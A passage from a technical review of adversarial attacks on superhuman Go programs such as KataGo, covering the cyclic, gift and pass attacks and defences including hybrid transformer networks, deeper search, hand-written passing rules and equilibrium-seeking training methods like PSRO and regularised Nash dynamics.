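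This evidence makes it unlikely that a few more layers would help. It also counts against the idea that the weakness comes from difficulty carrying information over long distances, since an 11-by-11 board is small and every layer of the transformer can reach all of it. Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer, or another architecture, might still solve the problem.

The length of training is harder to dismiss. The transformer's training took 563 GPU-days, about 2.6% of the compute used to train KataGo's June 2022 network, and the transformer had not reached its limit. Further self-play added an estimated 100 Elo points (a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games), and a network of the same size trained on KataGo's games was about 277 points stronger. Transformers also tend to need more data than convolutional networks in image recognition before they benefit from their flexibility.

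But nothing in the experiment suggests that more self-play would remove the weakness. The transformer became more vulnerable as it grew stronger, and KataGo remained vulnerable after training with nearly 40 times as much compute. More self-play would help only if it produced more rings, or if the network became much better at generalising from the few it saw.

The result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, since a program without it has the same weakness. Scarce data may not be the whole explanation, because the transformer and KataGo also share self-play, tree search and input features. The transformer was never trained on positions with rings, and it might have learned more from them than KataGo's convolutional networks did.

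### Strength in other board games

The pure transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computing during play, which limits its practical value as a defence. Results from other programs are mixed. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 study of chess by Czech, Blüml and Kersting, in which convolutional networks beat both a transformer and a hybrid at equal computing cost. But a transformer version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, won a major computer chess cup the same year. In Go, Sagri and colleagues found that a transformer designed for efficiency performed about as well as convolutional networks, though it learned from recorded games rather than self-play.

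In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the strengths of convolutional networks and transformers. (This is Tai-Lin Wu, not KataGo's developer.) Their network, ResTNet, alternates between transformer blocks and residual blocks, the standard building blocks of AlphaZero, which each contain two convolutional layers. The transformer blocks treat every point on the board separately instead of grouping points into patches, so the network keeps exact positions when it switches between block types.

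The first experiment compared 11 arrangements of six blocks on a 9-by-9 board. Each network trained on a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. The network with six residual blocks won 54.6% of its games, and the one with six transformer blocks won 39.9%. The best arrangement, which won 60.8%, was two residual blocks followed by a transformer block, then the same three blocks again. Starting with a transformer block worked badly, perhaps because the network needs to recognise local shapes before it can relate them across the board.

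The margins of error, about two percentage points either way, account for chance in the games but not in training. Moving one transformer block one place later cut the winning design's score to 49.1%, so some of the differences may come from one training run going better than another. But the pattern also held on full-size boards, where a ten-block version beat ten residual blocks in both Go and Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

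### ResTNet against the cyclic adversary

For full-size Go, Ju and colleagues saved computing by training on a million games between strong amateurs on an online server. They trained two networks on these games, one with ten residual blocks and a hybrid with seven residual and three transformer blocks. They then ran several tests of whether each network could use information from across the board.

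| Test on a 19-by-19 board | Ten residual blocks | Hybrid (ResTNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Average error on who ends up owning the ring (0 is perfect, 4 is worst) | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Successful attacks by the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The ownership test uses 24 published games in which the cyclic adversary played KataGo. Each network had an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and Ju and colleagues averaged the squared error over each game. The hybrid's error was lower than the residual network's in 20 of the 24 games. It was still above 1, the error a network would get by predicting 0 everywhere, in 11 games, compared with 20 for the residual network.

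In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on the stones far ahead. Ju and colleagues froze the trained networks and added a small output that learned to predict, from the numbers inside each network, whether the group would escape. The hybrid scored better in a test on 166,500 ladders. This suggests that its transformer blocks carry information across the board, since ladders require that but don't involve rings.

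The most relevant test played games against the original cyclic adversary. Ju and colleagues took a starting position from each of the 24 published games, with a ring already on the board, and had each network play every position 30 times, for 720 games per network. To win, a network had to detect the danger and then find a correct sequence of moves. With the hybrid, the adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91% overall and was lower in all 24 positions.

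This consistency makes luck in the games an unlikely explanation. However, the attack's success rate against the hybrid varied widely around the average. It was zero from one position and at least 40% from seven others, including 50% from the worst. Ju and colleagues do not state how much either network searched, so it is unclear how much of the hybrid's improvement would remain with deeper search, which might have protected the residual network too.

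The experiment is only a limited test of the architecture as a defence, because the adversary was a fixed attack trained against KataGo. The pure transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the same adversary from an empty board, but lost 78% to a version trained against the transformer itself. The two experiments' figures are not directly comparable because the starting positions differ. Still, the pure transformer's results show that the hybrid's 23.91% is weak evidence of what a newly trained attacker could achieve.

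The networks were also small, with ten blocks compared with 40 in the KataGo network that the original adversary attacked. Their opponents were early ten-block KataGo networks, far weaker than the current ones. Ju and colleagues think that self-play training might further reduce the success of attacks, since their networks had learned only from human games. The pure transformer's history suggests otherwise, because its vulnerability to the same adversary appeared during self-play and did not fade.

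Finally, every game began with a ring on the board. This is a fair test of whether a network can get out of the trap, but not of whether an adversary can lead it into one. A player that avoids forming rings might hardly ever face these positions. But an attacker choosing its own positions would look for the rings that the hybrid handles worst. It could start with the 24 test positions, which gave success rates of up to 50% even though they were picked for use against another program.

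No later study seems to have trained a new attacker against a hybrid or pure transformer Go program. In May, KataGo's *Releases* (2026) announced experimental support for training transformers, so a much larger network to attack may soon be available. It could combine the new architecture with KataGo's stock of ring positions, which neither experiment tried.

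## More search and hand-written rules during play

Retraining and new architectures both require training a network. Two other defences take less effort and leave the network unchanged. The program can search more positions before each move, or its developer can add hand-written rules to the code around the network.

### How search corrects a misjudgement

With unlimited search, even a program with a poor network would play perfectly, since it could follow every line of play to the end and count the score. A real search covers a tiny fraction of those lines, and the network largely determines which ones.

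A low policy probability can keep the right move out of the search for a long time. Suppose one move has received nearly all of the $S$ visits so far. Under KataGo's search formula, that move's exploration bonus is then close to zero. Another move with policy probability $\hat\pi$ gets its first visit only when

$$\alpha\,\hat\pi\,\sqrt{S}\;\ge\; g \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad S\;\ge\;\left(\frac{g}{\alpha\,\hat\pi}\right)^2$$

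where $g$ is the gap between the two moves' value estimates. There is usually a gap even before the search has tried the second move, because KataGo rates an unexplored move at the average for the current position minus a penalty. With $\alpha=1$ and a gap of 0.1, a move with a policy probability of 1% gets its first visit after 100 visits. At 0.1% it waits for 10,000 visits, and at 0.01% for a million.

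This problem gets worse when the refutation is many moves deep. If the network also wrongly evaluates the position after the right move, the search has to continue until it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. Suppose the critical move at each step gets a tenth of the visits. Out of 4,096 visits, about four would reach the position three moves ahead, but it would take 100 million visits to get one visit eight moves ahead. The first few visits to find the refutation also have little effect, because the search averages them with thousands of optimistic evaluations. A real search does better than this calculation suggests, because visits shift quickly towards a refutation once its value starts to stand out, but the search still has to find the refutation first.

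The cyclic attack creates both difficulties, because KataGo neither favours the saving moves nor sees the danger until the capture is close.

### Win rates at higher visit counts

Adding search lowers every attacker's win rate, but by very different amounts. The first four columns below come from Tseng and colleagues, who took the original attack's figures from Wang and colleagues.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Rough estimate for an ordinary opponent |
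|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 → 10 million | 97% → 72% | 97% → under 1% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 → 65,536 | 65% → 27% | 65% → 6% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 → 65,536 | 59% → 42% | 59% → 5% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Atari | 512 → 4,096 | 81% → 4% | 81% → 25% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Stalling | 512 → 4,096 | 91% → 5% | 91% → 44% |

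The last column roughly estimates how much the extra search should help against an opponent that starts with the same win rate but wins by ordinary good play, and whose strength stays fixed while the victim searches more. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo points to an early KataGo network, or about 148 points per doubling, and that other KataGo networks gain at a similar rate. Sixteen times as much search, or four doublings, should therefore cut an evenly matched opponent's wins from 50% to about 3%. The estimate in the first row is the least reliable because it extends the trend far beyond the visit counts it is based on.

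As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues played each victim against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. As the victim's search increased, the strongest adversaries kept beating it more often than the copy did, while the win rates of the atari and gift adversaries fell quickly. Extra search therefore defends these networks well against some attacks but poorly against others, including the ring attacks that had won at 4,096 visits.

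The weaker attackers (the gift, atari and stalling adversaries) used 600 visits against the victim's 512, but this difference does not fully explain their wins. When Tseng's team cut them to 64 visits, they still won between 55% and 91% of games. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Wang's team also had to run the search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in reasonable time, and that much parallelism tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. But even a 58% win rate is far above what an ordinary opponent could manage.

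Searching ten million visits per move is also far too slow for normal use. Wang and colleagues put it at over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so KataGo would need more than six days for its half of a 300-move game. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals. At KataGo's speed on that consumer hardware, 65,536 visits would take roughly 24 seconds per move. That is practical in a serious game, but the program still loses 27% or 42% of games, depending on which ring attacker in the table it faces.

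### How much search a ring requires

More search may lower the adversary's win rate without making the victim evaluate rings more accurately. The adversary's own search predicts the victim's moves from the policy alone, so its predictions get worse as the victim searches more. A victim with more search may also form fewer rings for unrelated reasons.

To separate these effects, the Go expert on Wang's team took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then reran the search on those positions with more visits. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. More search therefore improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but it needs a lot more.

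Those games came from an early version of the adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished version had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and its traps were harder to detect. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the early version. The finished version's traps all took at least five moves, while six of the early version's took only three. An attacker trained against deep search can therefore partly cancel the benefit of that search by setting longer traps.

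Even the three-move traps were hard to detect. KataGo failed in all six at 5,000 visits and solved only two at 50,000. In one, it still failed at a million visits but found the right move at 2.5 million. A low policy probability for the saving move may explain these failures, since depth alone cannot.

The hardest test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. At the speed above, a billion visits would take more than four days per move.

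The attacker could also improve by using a slower search that simulates the victim's search. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, including five in which it had a winning position but let the ring escape. Wang's team replayed these five positions with the slower search, and the adversary found the winning move in all of them. It needed to simulate only ten victim visits in two of the positions, but 100,000 in the hardest. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. Published win rates against deep search may therefore be too low, even for an adversary that gets no further training.

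People can also carry out the attack against deep search. Without computer help, the same expert beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

### The gift attack, move by move

The gift attack is a much shorter trap. It relies on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. Rules like this stop players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever.

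In the simplest case, picture three points in a row, A, B and C, at the edge of an adversary group that looks dead. The victim has a stone on B, which stops the group from making an eye there, and A and C are empty. The following happens:

1. The victim plays A for no good reason. It now has two stones there, and their only liberty is C.
2. The adversary plays C and captures both.
3. The victim would like to play B again, which would capture the stone on C. But that would leave a victim stone on B with A and C empty, exactly as before the first move, so the superko rule forbids it.
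4. The victim has to play elsewhere, and the adversary takes B. The point A is now an eye.

Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". If the group already had one eye, it now has two and lives. The victim might escape by first making a serious threat elsewhere. Once the adversary answers, the whole-board position has changed, so the recapture is legal. The attack therefore works best when the victim has few threats.

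*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one game in detail. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later invades KataGo's territory with stones that correct play would capture. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, which does no harm at that point. At move 263 the adversary forms an eye at the top of the board, so giving away more stones there becomes dangerous. KataGo gives away two stones at move 344, and the adversary captures them at move 345 and completes its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

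The gift would gain nothing even if KataGo could recapture, since recapturing would only restore the earlier position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids. This doesn't help, possibly because the input describes the current position, and the forbidden recapture is still two moves away at the time of the gift. The rule also hardly ever affects the result of a normal game, so self-play gives the network little training on the exception.

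The gift attack is easier for search to handle than the ring attack. Search applies the rules exactly, so it finds within three moves that the recapture is illegal, and one move later the adversary has an ordinary group with two eyes. Nearly any move other than the gift also avoids the problem. In the ring attack, only a few moves may save the group, and the network's evaluation can stay wrong until the capture is almost complete.

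The expert's attempts to copy the attack fit this explanation. He received gifts and won when KataGo used one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. The trained adversary, however, succeeds at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the adversary balances the value of moves across the board, so that the gift looks attractive and KataGo searches too little of what follows.

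The attack also depends on which rules are used. Japanese rules have no superko rule, as the forum discussion *A Curious Position* points out, so the victim could recapture. According to KataGo's rules documentation, many Chinese tournaments prohibit "sending two, returning one". Changing the rules removes this trap but does not stop attacks based on rings.

### A ban on early passing

Wang's team used a hand-written rule to stop their first successful attack. In this pass attack, the adversary claims a corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but without search it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, the adversary gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for empty areas that also touch adversary stones.

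This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and took only 20.4 GPU-days to train. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and was set to use. Some people suggested that it was following the human custom of agreeing on which stones are dead and removing them before counting. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play.

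A little search defeats the attack, because the search finds the true score after the two passes. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. When the adversary used the slower method that simulates the victim's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

The hand-written defence works without search. It prevents KataGo from passing until no useful move remains, which requires an exact test of what counts as settled. KataGo's rules supply one:

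- A group is pass-alive if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed on every turn.
- An enclosed region is pass-alive territory if every friendly group on its border is pass-alive and at most one point in the region does not touch such a group. This leaves the opponent no room to make two eyes inside.

A standard algorithm from 1976 computes which groups are pass-alive. After each search, the patched program sets the probability of passing to zero if it still has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. It also cannot play inside that territory, which prevents it from filling in its own eyes while waiting for the game to end.

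The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened the program only slightly. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits, a loss of about 30 Elo points.

But the next attacker, trained against the patched program, found the cyclic attack. This attack also worked without the patch, winning 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits and 95.7% against the patched one. The rule had fixed the passing mistake but left a worse one in place. It also helped the researchers find the cyclic attack. According to the website's page *Pass attack*, they introduced the rule to keep training from getting stuck on the passing trick.

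### Rules that create new weaknesses

The ban causes a new mistake. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave it alone and pass once the rest of the board is finished. The patched program can't pass, so it has to make a move that damages its own position. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched program plays into the seki and loses by 25.5.

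Wang's team found this because another adversary, which began training from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions consistently. It exploited the defence itself, beating the patched program but losing to the original.

A KataGo setting called conservativePass had a similar side effect. It stops the program from passing to end the game immediately, even when doing so would win. When the stalling adversary plays Black, its opening passes rely on this setting, because the victim could otherwise pass in reply and win on White's 6.5 extra points. Tseng's team found that the attack stops working as Black with the setting turned off, but they expect that an attacker trained without the setting would have found another ring attack.

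KataGo's developers later changed how the search treats passing. In some positions, the network is badly wrong and search would normally correct it, but if the search tried a pass, a pass in reply could delay or prevent the correction. KataGo's release notes *Various bugfixes for search and training* describe an option to reduce this problem. A later release, *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes* (2025), added another option that makes the search examine both passing and other moves whenever a pass would end the game, provided it has enough visits. This approach seems less likely to cause mistakes like those in seki, because it makes the search compare the choices without banning either. Neither set of notes reports a test against a trained attacker.

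The passing trick is unusually easy to patch because an algorithm can determine exactly when a region is settled. There is no comparably simple test for whether a surrounded ring will survive. That depends on the liberties, eyes and possible captures of every group involved, which the program needs its network and search to judge. The project's main page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also says that the team could patch the passing trick by hand but that the cyclic attack was much harder to defend against.

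### Input features for ladders and rings

Hand-written code can also give the network information it has trouble working out alone. KataGo already has an input that marks the stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. Wang and colleagues credit KataGo's improvements, including features like this one, with protecting it from some weaknesses known in other Go programs.

A similar input could mark stones that form a closed ring. A program can easily detect a ring by tracing connected stones and checking whether they enclose an area, and it can count the ring's liberties without counting any twice. Giving the network this information would test the theory that KataGo misjudges rings because its network double-counts liberties. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

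The feature might not be enough. Most moves in a ladder are forced, so a short calculation can usually settle the outcome, but a fight around a ring has many branches, and marking the ring would not show whether it is in danger. Rings are also rare in self-play, so the network would have few chances to learn what the new input means. KataGo already has an input for moves that the superko rule forbids, yet it is still vulnerable to the gift attack. A ring feature would probably need to be combined with training on ring positions, and then tested against a newly trained attacker.

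### Small boards and opening books

On a small enough board, search and stored analysis may come close to perfect play, leaving an adversary nothing to exploit. The known attacks stop working on smaller boards. The original cyclic adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. Of the later adversaries Tseng's team tested, the gift adversary and the ninth adversary from the retraining rounds needed at least 11 by 11, and the atari adversary needed 15 by 15.

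The adversaries also won some games on 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, but through ordinary play as Black, without their usual tricks. The scoring settings made these wins easier, favouring Black so strongly that KataGo always won as Black against itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the game is small enough on these boards for an adversary to learn competent play against the victim's usual moves.

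The lack of attacks on small boards is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adversaries were hardly trained on them. In Tseng's experiments, 53.6% of training games used the full board, while 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards each made up only 0.7%. An adversary trained mainly on small boards might find a new attack.

Opening books provide a stronger argument. They store the results of long analysis, so a program can look up a position instead of relying on its network's first judgement. KataGo's developer considers Go on an 8-by-8 board "tentatively" solved, meaning that KataGo's analysis covers most of the best opening lines accurately, but this is not proven and less important lines remain uncertain.

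KataGo's play on the 9-by-9 board is not yet free of errors, although it has a special network and opening books for that size. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes an expansion of the books that made the compressed data about 70% larger. Most lines previously rated as draws stayed draws, and the developer knew of no main line that the new analysis had refuted. But some positions deeper in the books changed from clearly winning to clearly losing. An attacker could look for errors like these, or play an unusual move that the books don't cover.

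Tseng and colleagues wanted lessons for tasks too complex for near-perfect play, such as the full 19-by-19 game, so they did not pursue small boards as a defence. A book of prepared moves could store the correct reply to particular traps, but an attacker could vary the surrounding stones until the position no longer matched any in the book.

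## The theory of training towards an unexploitable strategy

Programs defended by retraining, new architectures, deeper search or hand-written rules still train mainly through self-play. Other methods replace plain self-play with training that aims for an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Some of these methods have been proven to reach one, but the proofs depend on conditions that may not hold in Go.

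### Why nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Take an equilibrium $(\sigma^*,\tau^*)$ of a two-player zero-sum game with value $v$. If the opponent swaps $\tau^*$ for any other strategy $\tau$, the opponent's average payoff cannot rise. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the first player's payoff cannot fall:

$$u(\sigma^*,\tau)\;\ge\;u(\sigma^*,\tau^*)=v\qquad\text{for every }\tau$$

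$\sigma^*$ therefore has zero exploitability, even against an opponent who knows the whole strategy and has unlimited computing power. This argument fails with three players, because a change in the second player's strategy could hurt the first player and benefit the third.

The guarantee is about the worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. In Go, where White's extra half point rules out draws, an equilibrium player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games on average against any opponent.

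Go does not require random play, unlike rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable choice loses. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) points out that deterministic play is enough in two-player zero-sum games where the players take turns and see everything. Backward induction shows why. The score settles who has won a finished game. One move earlier, the player to move wins if any move leads to a won ending, and otherwise loses. Repeating this step back to the empty board labels every position as won or lost. If a player always moves to a won position, knowing the move in advance does not help the opponent. Go has far too many positions for anyone to carry out this calculation, but it shows that a perfect program could play the same way every time.

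### Why self-play can miss the equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play trains each new strategy to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first strategy always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock again. The cycle never ends, and every strategy in it has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

Learning more gradually does not solve this. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) studied a family of learning rules that favour actions with good past results but keep some probability on the others. It proved that in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, the players' policies keep returning close to where they started. For many such rules, the average of all the policies approaches an equilibrium, even though the current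 policy never settles.

Fictitious play uses that average directly by training each new strategy against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. It is one of the idealised forms of self-play that provably converge to an equilibrium, but it can be slow. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that its speed can depend on how it chooses between equally good responses, even in some very simple games.

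Since Go has a deterministic equilibrium, self-play does not have to cycle through the same strategies, but it can still stop improving too early. When both copies of a program misjudge rings of stones, no small change to either copy's play improves its results, so the pair can look like an equilibrium. A real equilibrium must withstand every possible change, including a hundred-move plan to build a ring and capture it.

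### Cycles among strong players

A set of players is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. If strong Go players were transitive, a program that kept beating its predecessors would also keep improving against everyone else, and plain self-play would be enough.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that real games come close to this at high levels of skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because few styles work at a very high level and there are few ways to play so badly that you lose to everyone.

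They prove that long cycles exist among weaker strategies. In Go, each player can use the opening moves to spell out an identification number by placing stones on one half of the board. There are about $2^{1000}$ possible numbers. Both strategies then look up the two numbers in a prearranged table, and the one marked as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. But these strategies are hardly trying to win, so the proof does not show whether strong players form such cycles.

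Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments as evidence for the narrowing at the top. They generated about 1,000 players for each of several small games by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, then had the players play one another. The results had the predicted shape, including in Go on a 3-by-3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in real-world chess. It counts three-player cycles using a matrix $A$ in which $A_{ij}=1$ if strategy $i$ beats strategy $j$ and 0 otherwise. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $A^3$ is the number of these cycles that pass through strategy $i$.

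The shape affects how many opponents a program needs in training. In an idealised version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it. Cycles occur only within a layer. A new strategy that beats a whole layer must therefore come from a higher one, so near the top, where layers are small, a handful of training opponents would be enough.

The simple version of this idea has a counterexample in Go, where amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. A cycle cannot cross layers, so all three would have to share one layer, which would stretch from beginners to superhuman programs.

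Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version of their claim, which compares the best mixtures of strategies from each level and allows individual upsets, so the Go cycle does not refute it. The spinning top must also narrow eventually, since a perfect player never loses a match. The cycle does show that a program can beat every human at ordinary Go and still be too far from perfect play to benefit from that narrowing.

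The experiments could hardly have detected this, because the players were general-purpose search programs, none of them trained to beat one particular opponent, and a 3-by-3 board has no room for a cyclic attack. Czarnecki and colleagues did recognise that a learning algorithm trained to beat a given set of opponents might find a weak strategy that happens to do so.

### Policy-space response oracles

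If beating the latest opponent isn't enough, a program can keep the old opponents and train against a suitable mixture of them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which works as follows:

1. Start with a small population of strategies, such as one that moves at random.
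2. Play the members against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks a member of the population, and solve it. The solution is a mixture that gives each member a probability.
4. Train a new strategy against opponents drawn from that mixture, using reinforcement learning. This is an approximate best response.
5. Add the new strategy to the population, fill in its row and column of the table, and repeat from step 3.

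The fourth step also tests the current solution. If an exact best response gains nothing against the mixture, the mixture's exploitability is zero and the algorithm can stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the rounds go like this:

| Population | Solution of the table | Exploitability of the solution | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
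| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None that gains anything |

In rock-paper-scissors, training against only the latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock, so it keeps cycling. PSRO keeps all three strategies in its table, so it finds the mixture that none of them can beat.

When the solutions and best responses are exact, this procedure is the older double oracle algorithm. If the game has finitely many strategies, the algorithm always finishes, because every round before the last adds a new strategy to the population.

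PSRO becomes fictitious play if it weights all strategies equally, and it produces the endless cycle described above if it puts all the weight on the newest finished strategy. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a best response to an equilibrium mixture may play badly in situations that no strategy in the mixture brings about, so they experimented with giving every member of the population at least a small probability. This problem matters for Go because the known failures occur in positions that ordinary opponents rarely create.

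### How large the population can become

Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that double oracle may have to list every strategy in the game before it finishes. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how quickly that list grows. Player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors games, both players see the choice, and they then play it once. A complete strategy for Player 2 needs a move for each game, so Player 2 has $3^2=9$ strategies. In 122 of 150 runs, PSRO had to add all nine. With ten games to choose from, Player 2 would have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ strategies.

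The population grows so fast because PSRO picks one member at the start of a game and follows it to the end. If one member plays the right move in one situation and a second member plays it in another, PSRO cannot combine them without training a third. McAleer and colleagues' algorithm, extensive-form double oracle (XDO), combines the population's moves separately at every decision point, which limits the number of rounds to the number of decision points. Each round can still take a lot of computation, and *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that the total number of samples XDO needs can grow exponentially in the worst case. Go also has far too many decision points for the limit on rounds to help.

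Double oracle can also take many rounds when the equilibrium is simple. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, two players each choose a number without seeing the other's choice. The player with the larger number scores one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the largest number allowed. But the best response to a population whose largest number is 500 is 501, then 502, and so on, so double oracle moves up by only one each round. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game takes 20 moves, but the algorithm typically needs hundreds of thousands of rounds.

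The same slow climb can occur when the players see each other's digits as they go and every win counts equally, provided the algorithm always picks the smallest number that wins. The players choose each digit at the same time, so the result does not strictly cover turn-based games like Go. But picking the smallest winning number resembles what an attacker does when it alters its ring just enough to beat the latest victim.

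These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm say that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough for strong play, even in very large games. But a program can play strongly without being hard to exploit, as KataGo does.

### Learning rules that settle down

Two other methods change how a player learns from each game and need no growing population. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which programs have used to beat professional poker players, keeps a running total, called the regret, for every action at every decision point. The regret measures how much better the player would have done by always choosing that action there. The algorithm weights each result by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves would lead to that point, as if the player had been trying to reach it. In the standard version, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.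 In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. A table of regrets for Go would be impossibly large. A later version, Deep CFR, replaces the table with a neural network, but McAleer and colleagues note that its way of sampling games may be impractical when players have many possible moves.

Averaging is also awkward for neural networks. Averaging the weights of many networks does not generally produce one that plays their average policy. DeepNash, the Stratego program, therefore uses a learning rule designed to make the current policy itself converge. The rule, regularised Nash dynamics, changes a player's reward $r$ to

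$$\tilde r \;=\; r\;-\;\eta\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\;+\;\eta\,\log\frac{\pi'(a')}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(a')}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the player's policy gives to the chosen action $a$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, and the primed symbols are the opponent's equivalents. The size of the penalty is set by $\eta$. A player is penalised for choosing an action that its policy makes more likely than the reference does, and gets a small bonus for choosing one that its policy makes less likely. Averaged over all the player's actions, this is a net penalty unless the policy equals the reference. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.

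Each round of training adds the penalty, lets the players learn until their policies settle, and makes the settled policies the new references. The penalty makes the policies spiral inward instead of cycling endlessly. They first settle at an equilibrium of the modified game, but each new set of references brings them closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

Perolat and de Vylder's team illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and Player 1 wins if the coins match, while Player 2 wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. The team start with reference strategies that show heads 99.9% of the time and set $\eta=0.2$. Player 1 settles at 89.6% heads and Player 2 at 26.3%. Repeating the calculation with these as the new reference strategies gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%.

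### Do the guarantees hold in Go?

Perolat and Munos's team proved that regularised learning converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but only when every equilibrium gives some probability to every action. Go does not meet this condition, because an equilibrium player never throws away a won game and so must give some moves zero probability. The team conjectured that the result holds without this condition but could not prove it.

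Speed may be a greater obstacle. For the kind of penalty that DeepNash uses, the team proved that the distance $D$ between the current policies and the modified game's equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as

$$D(t)\;\le\;D(0)\,e^{-\eta\,\zeta\,t}$$

where $t$ is training time. The factor $\zeta$ is, roughly, the smallest probability with which chance and the other player's moves lead to any decision point. If some positions almost never occur, $\zeta$ is tiny and the guarantee allows training to take almost forever. Suppose a ring attack requires 20 particular moves, each with a probability of 5%. The chance of playing all 20 is $0.05^{20}$, or about one in $10^{26}$. Real learning could be much faster, since a few successful steps would make the rest more likely, but the theorem does not promise it.

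PSRO has a different weak point, because its proof assumes that the fourth step finds a better response whenever one exists. Reinforcement learning may miss one, as it did in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the retraining experiment. PSRO could then stop as if it had reached an equilibrium, with the ring weakness still in place.

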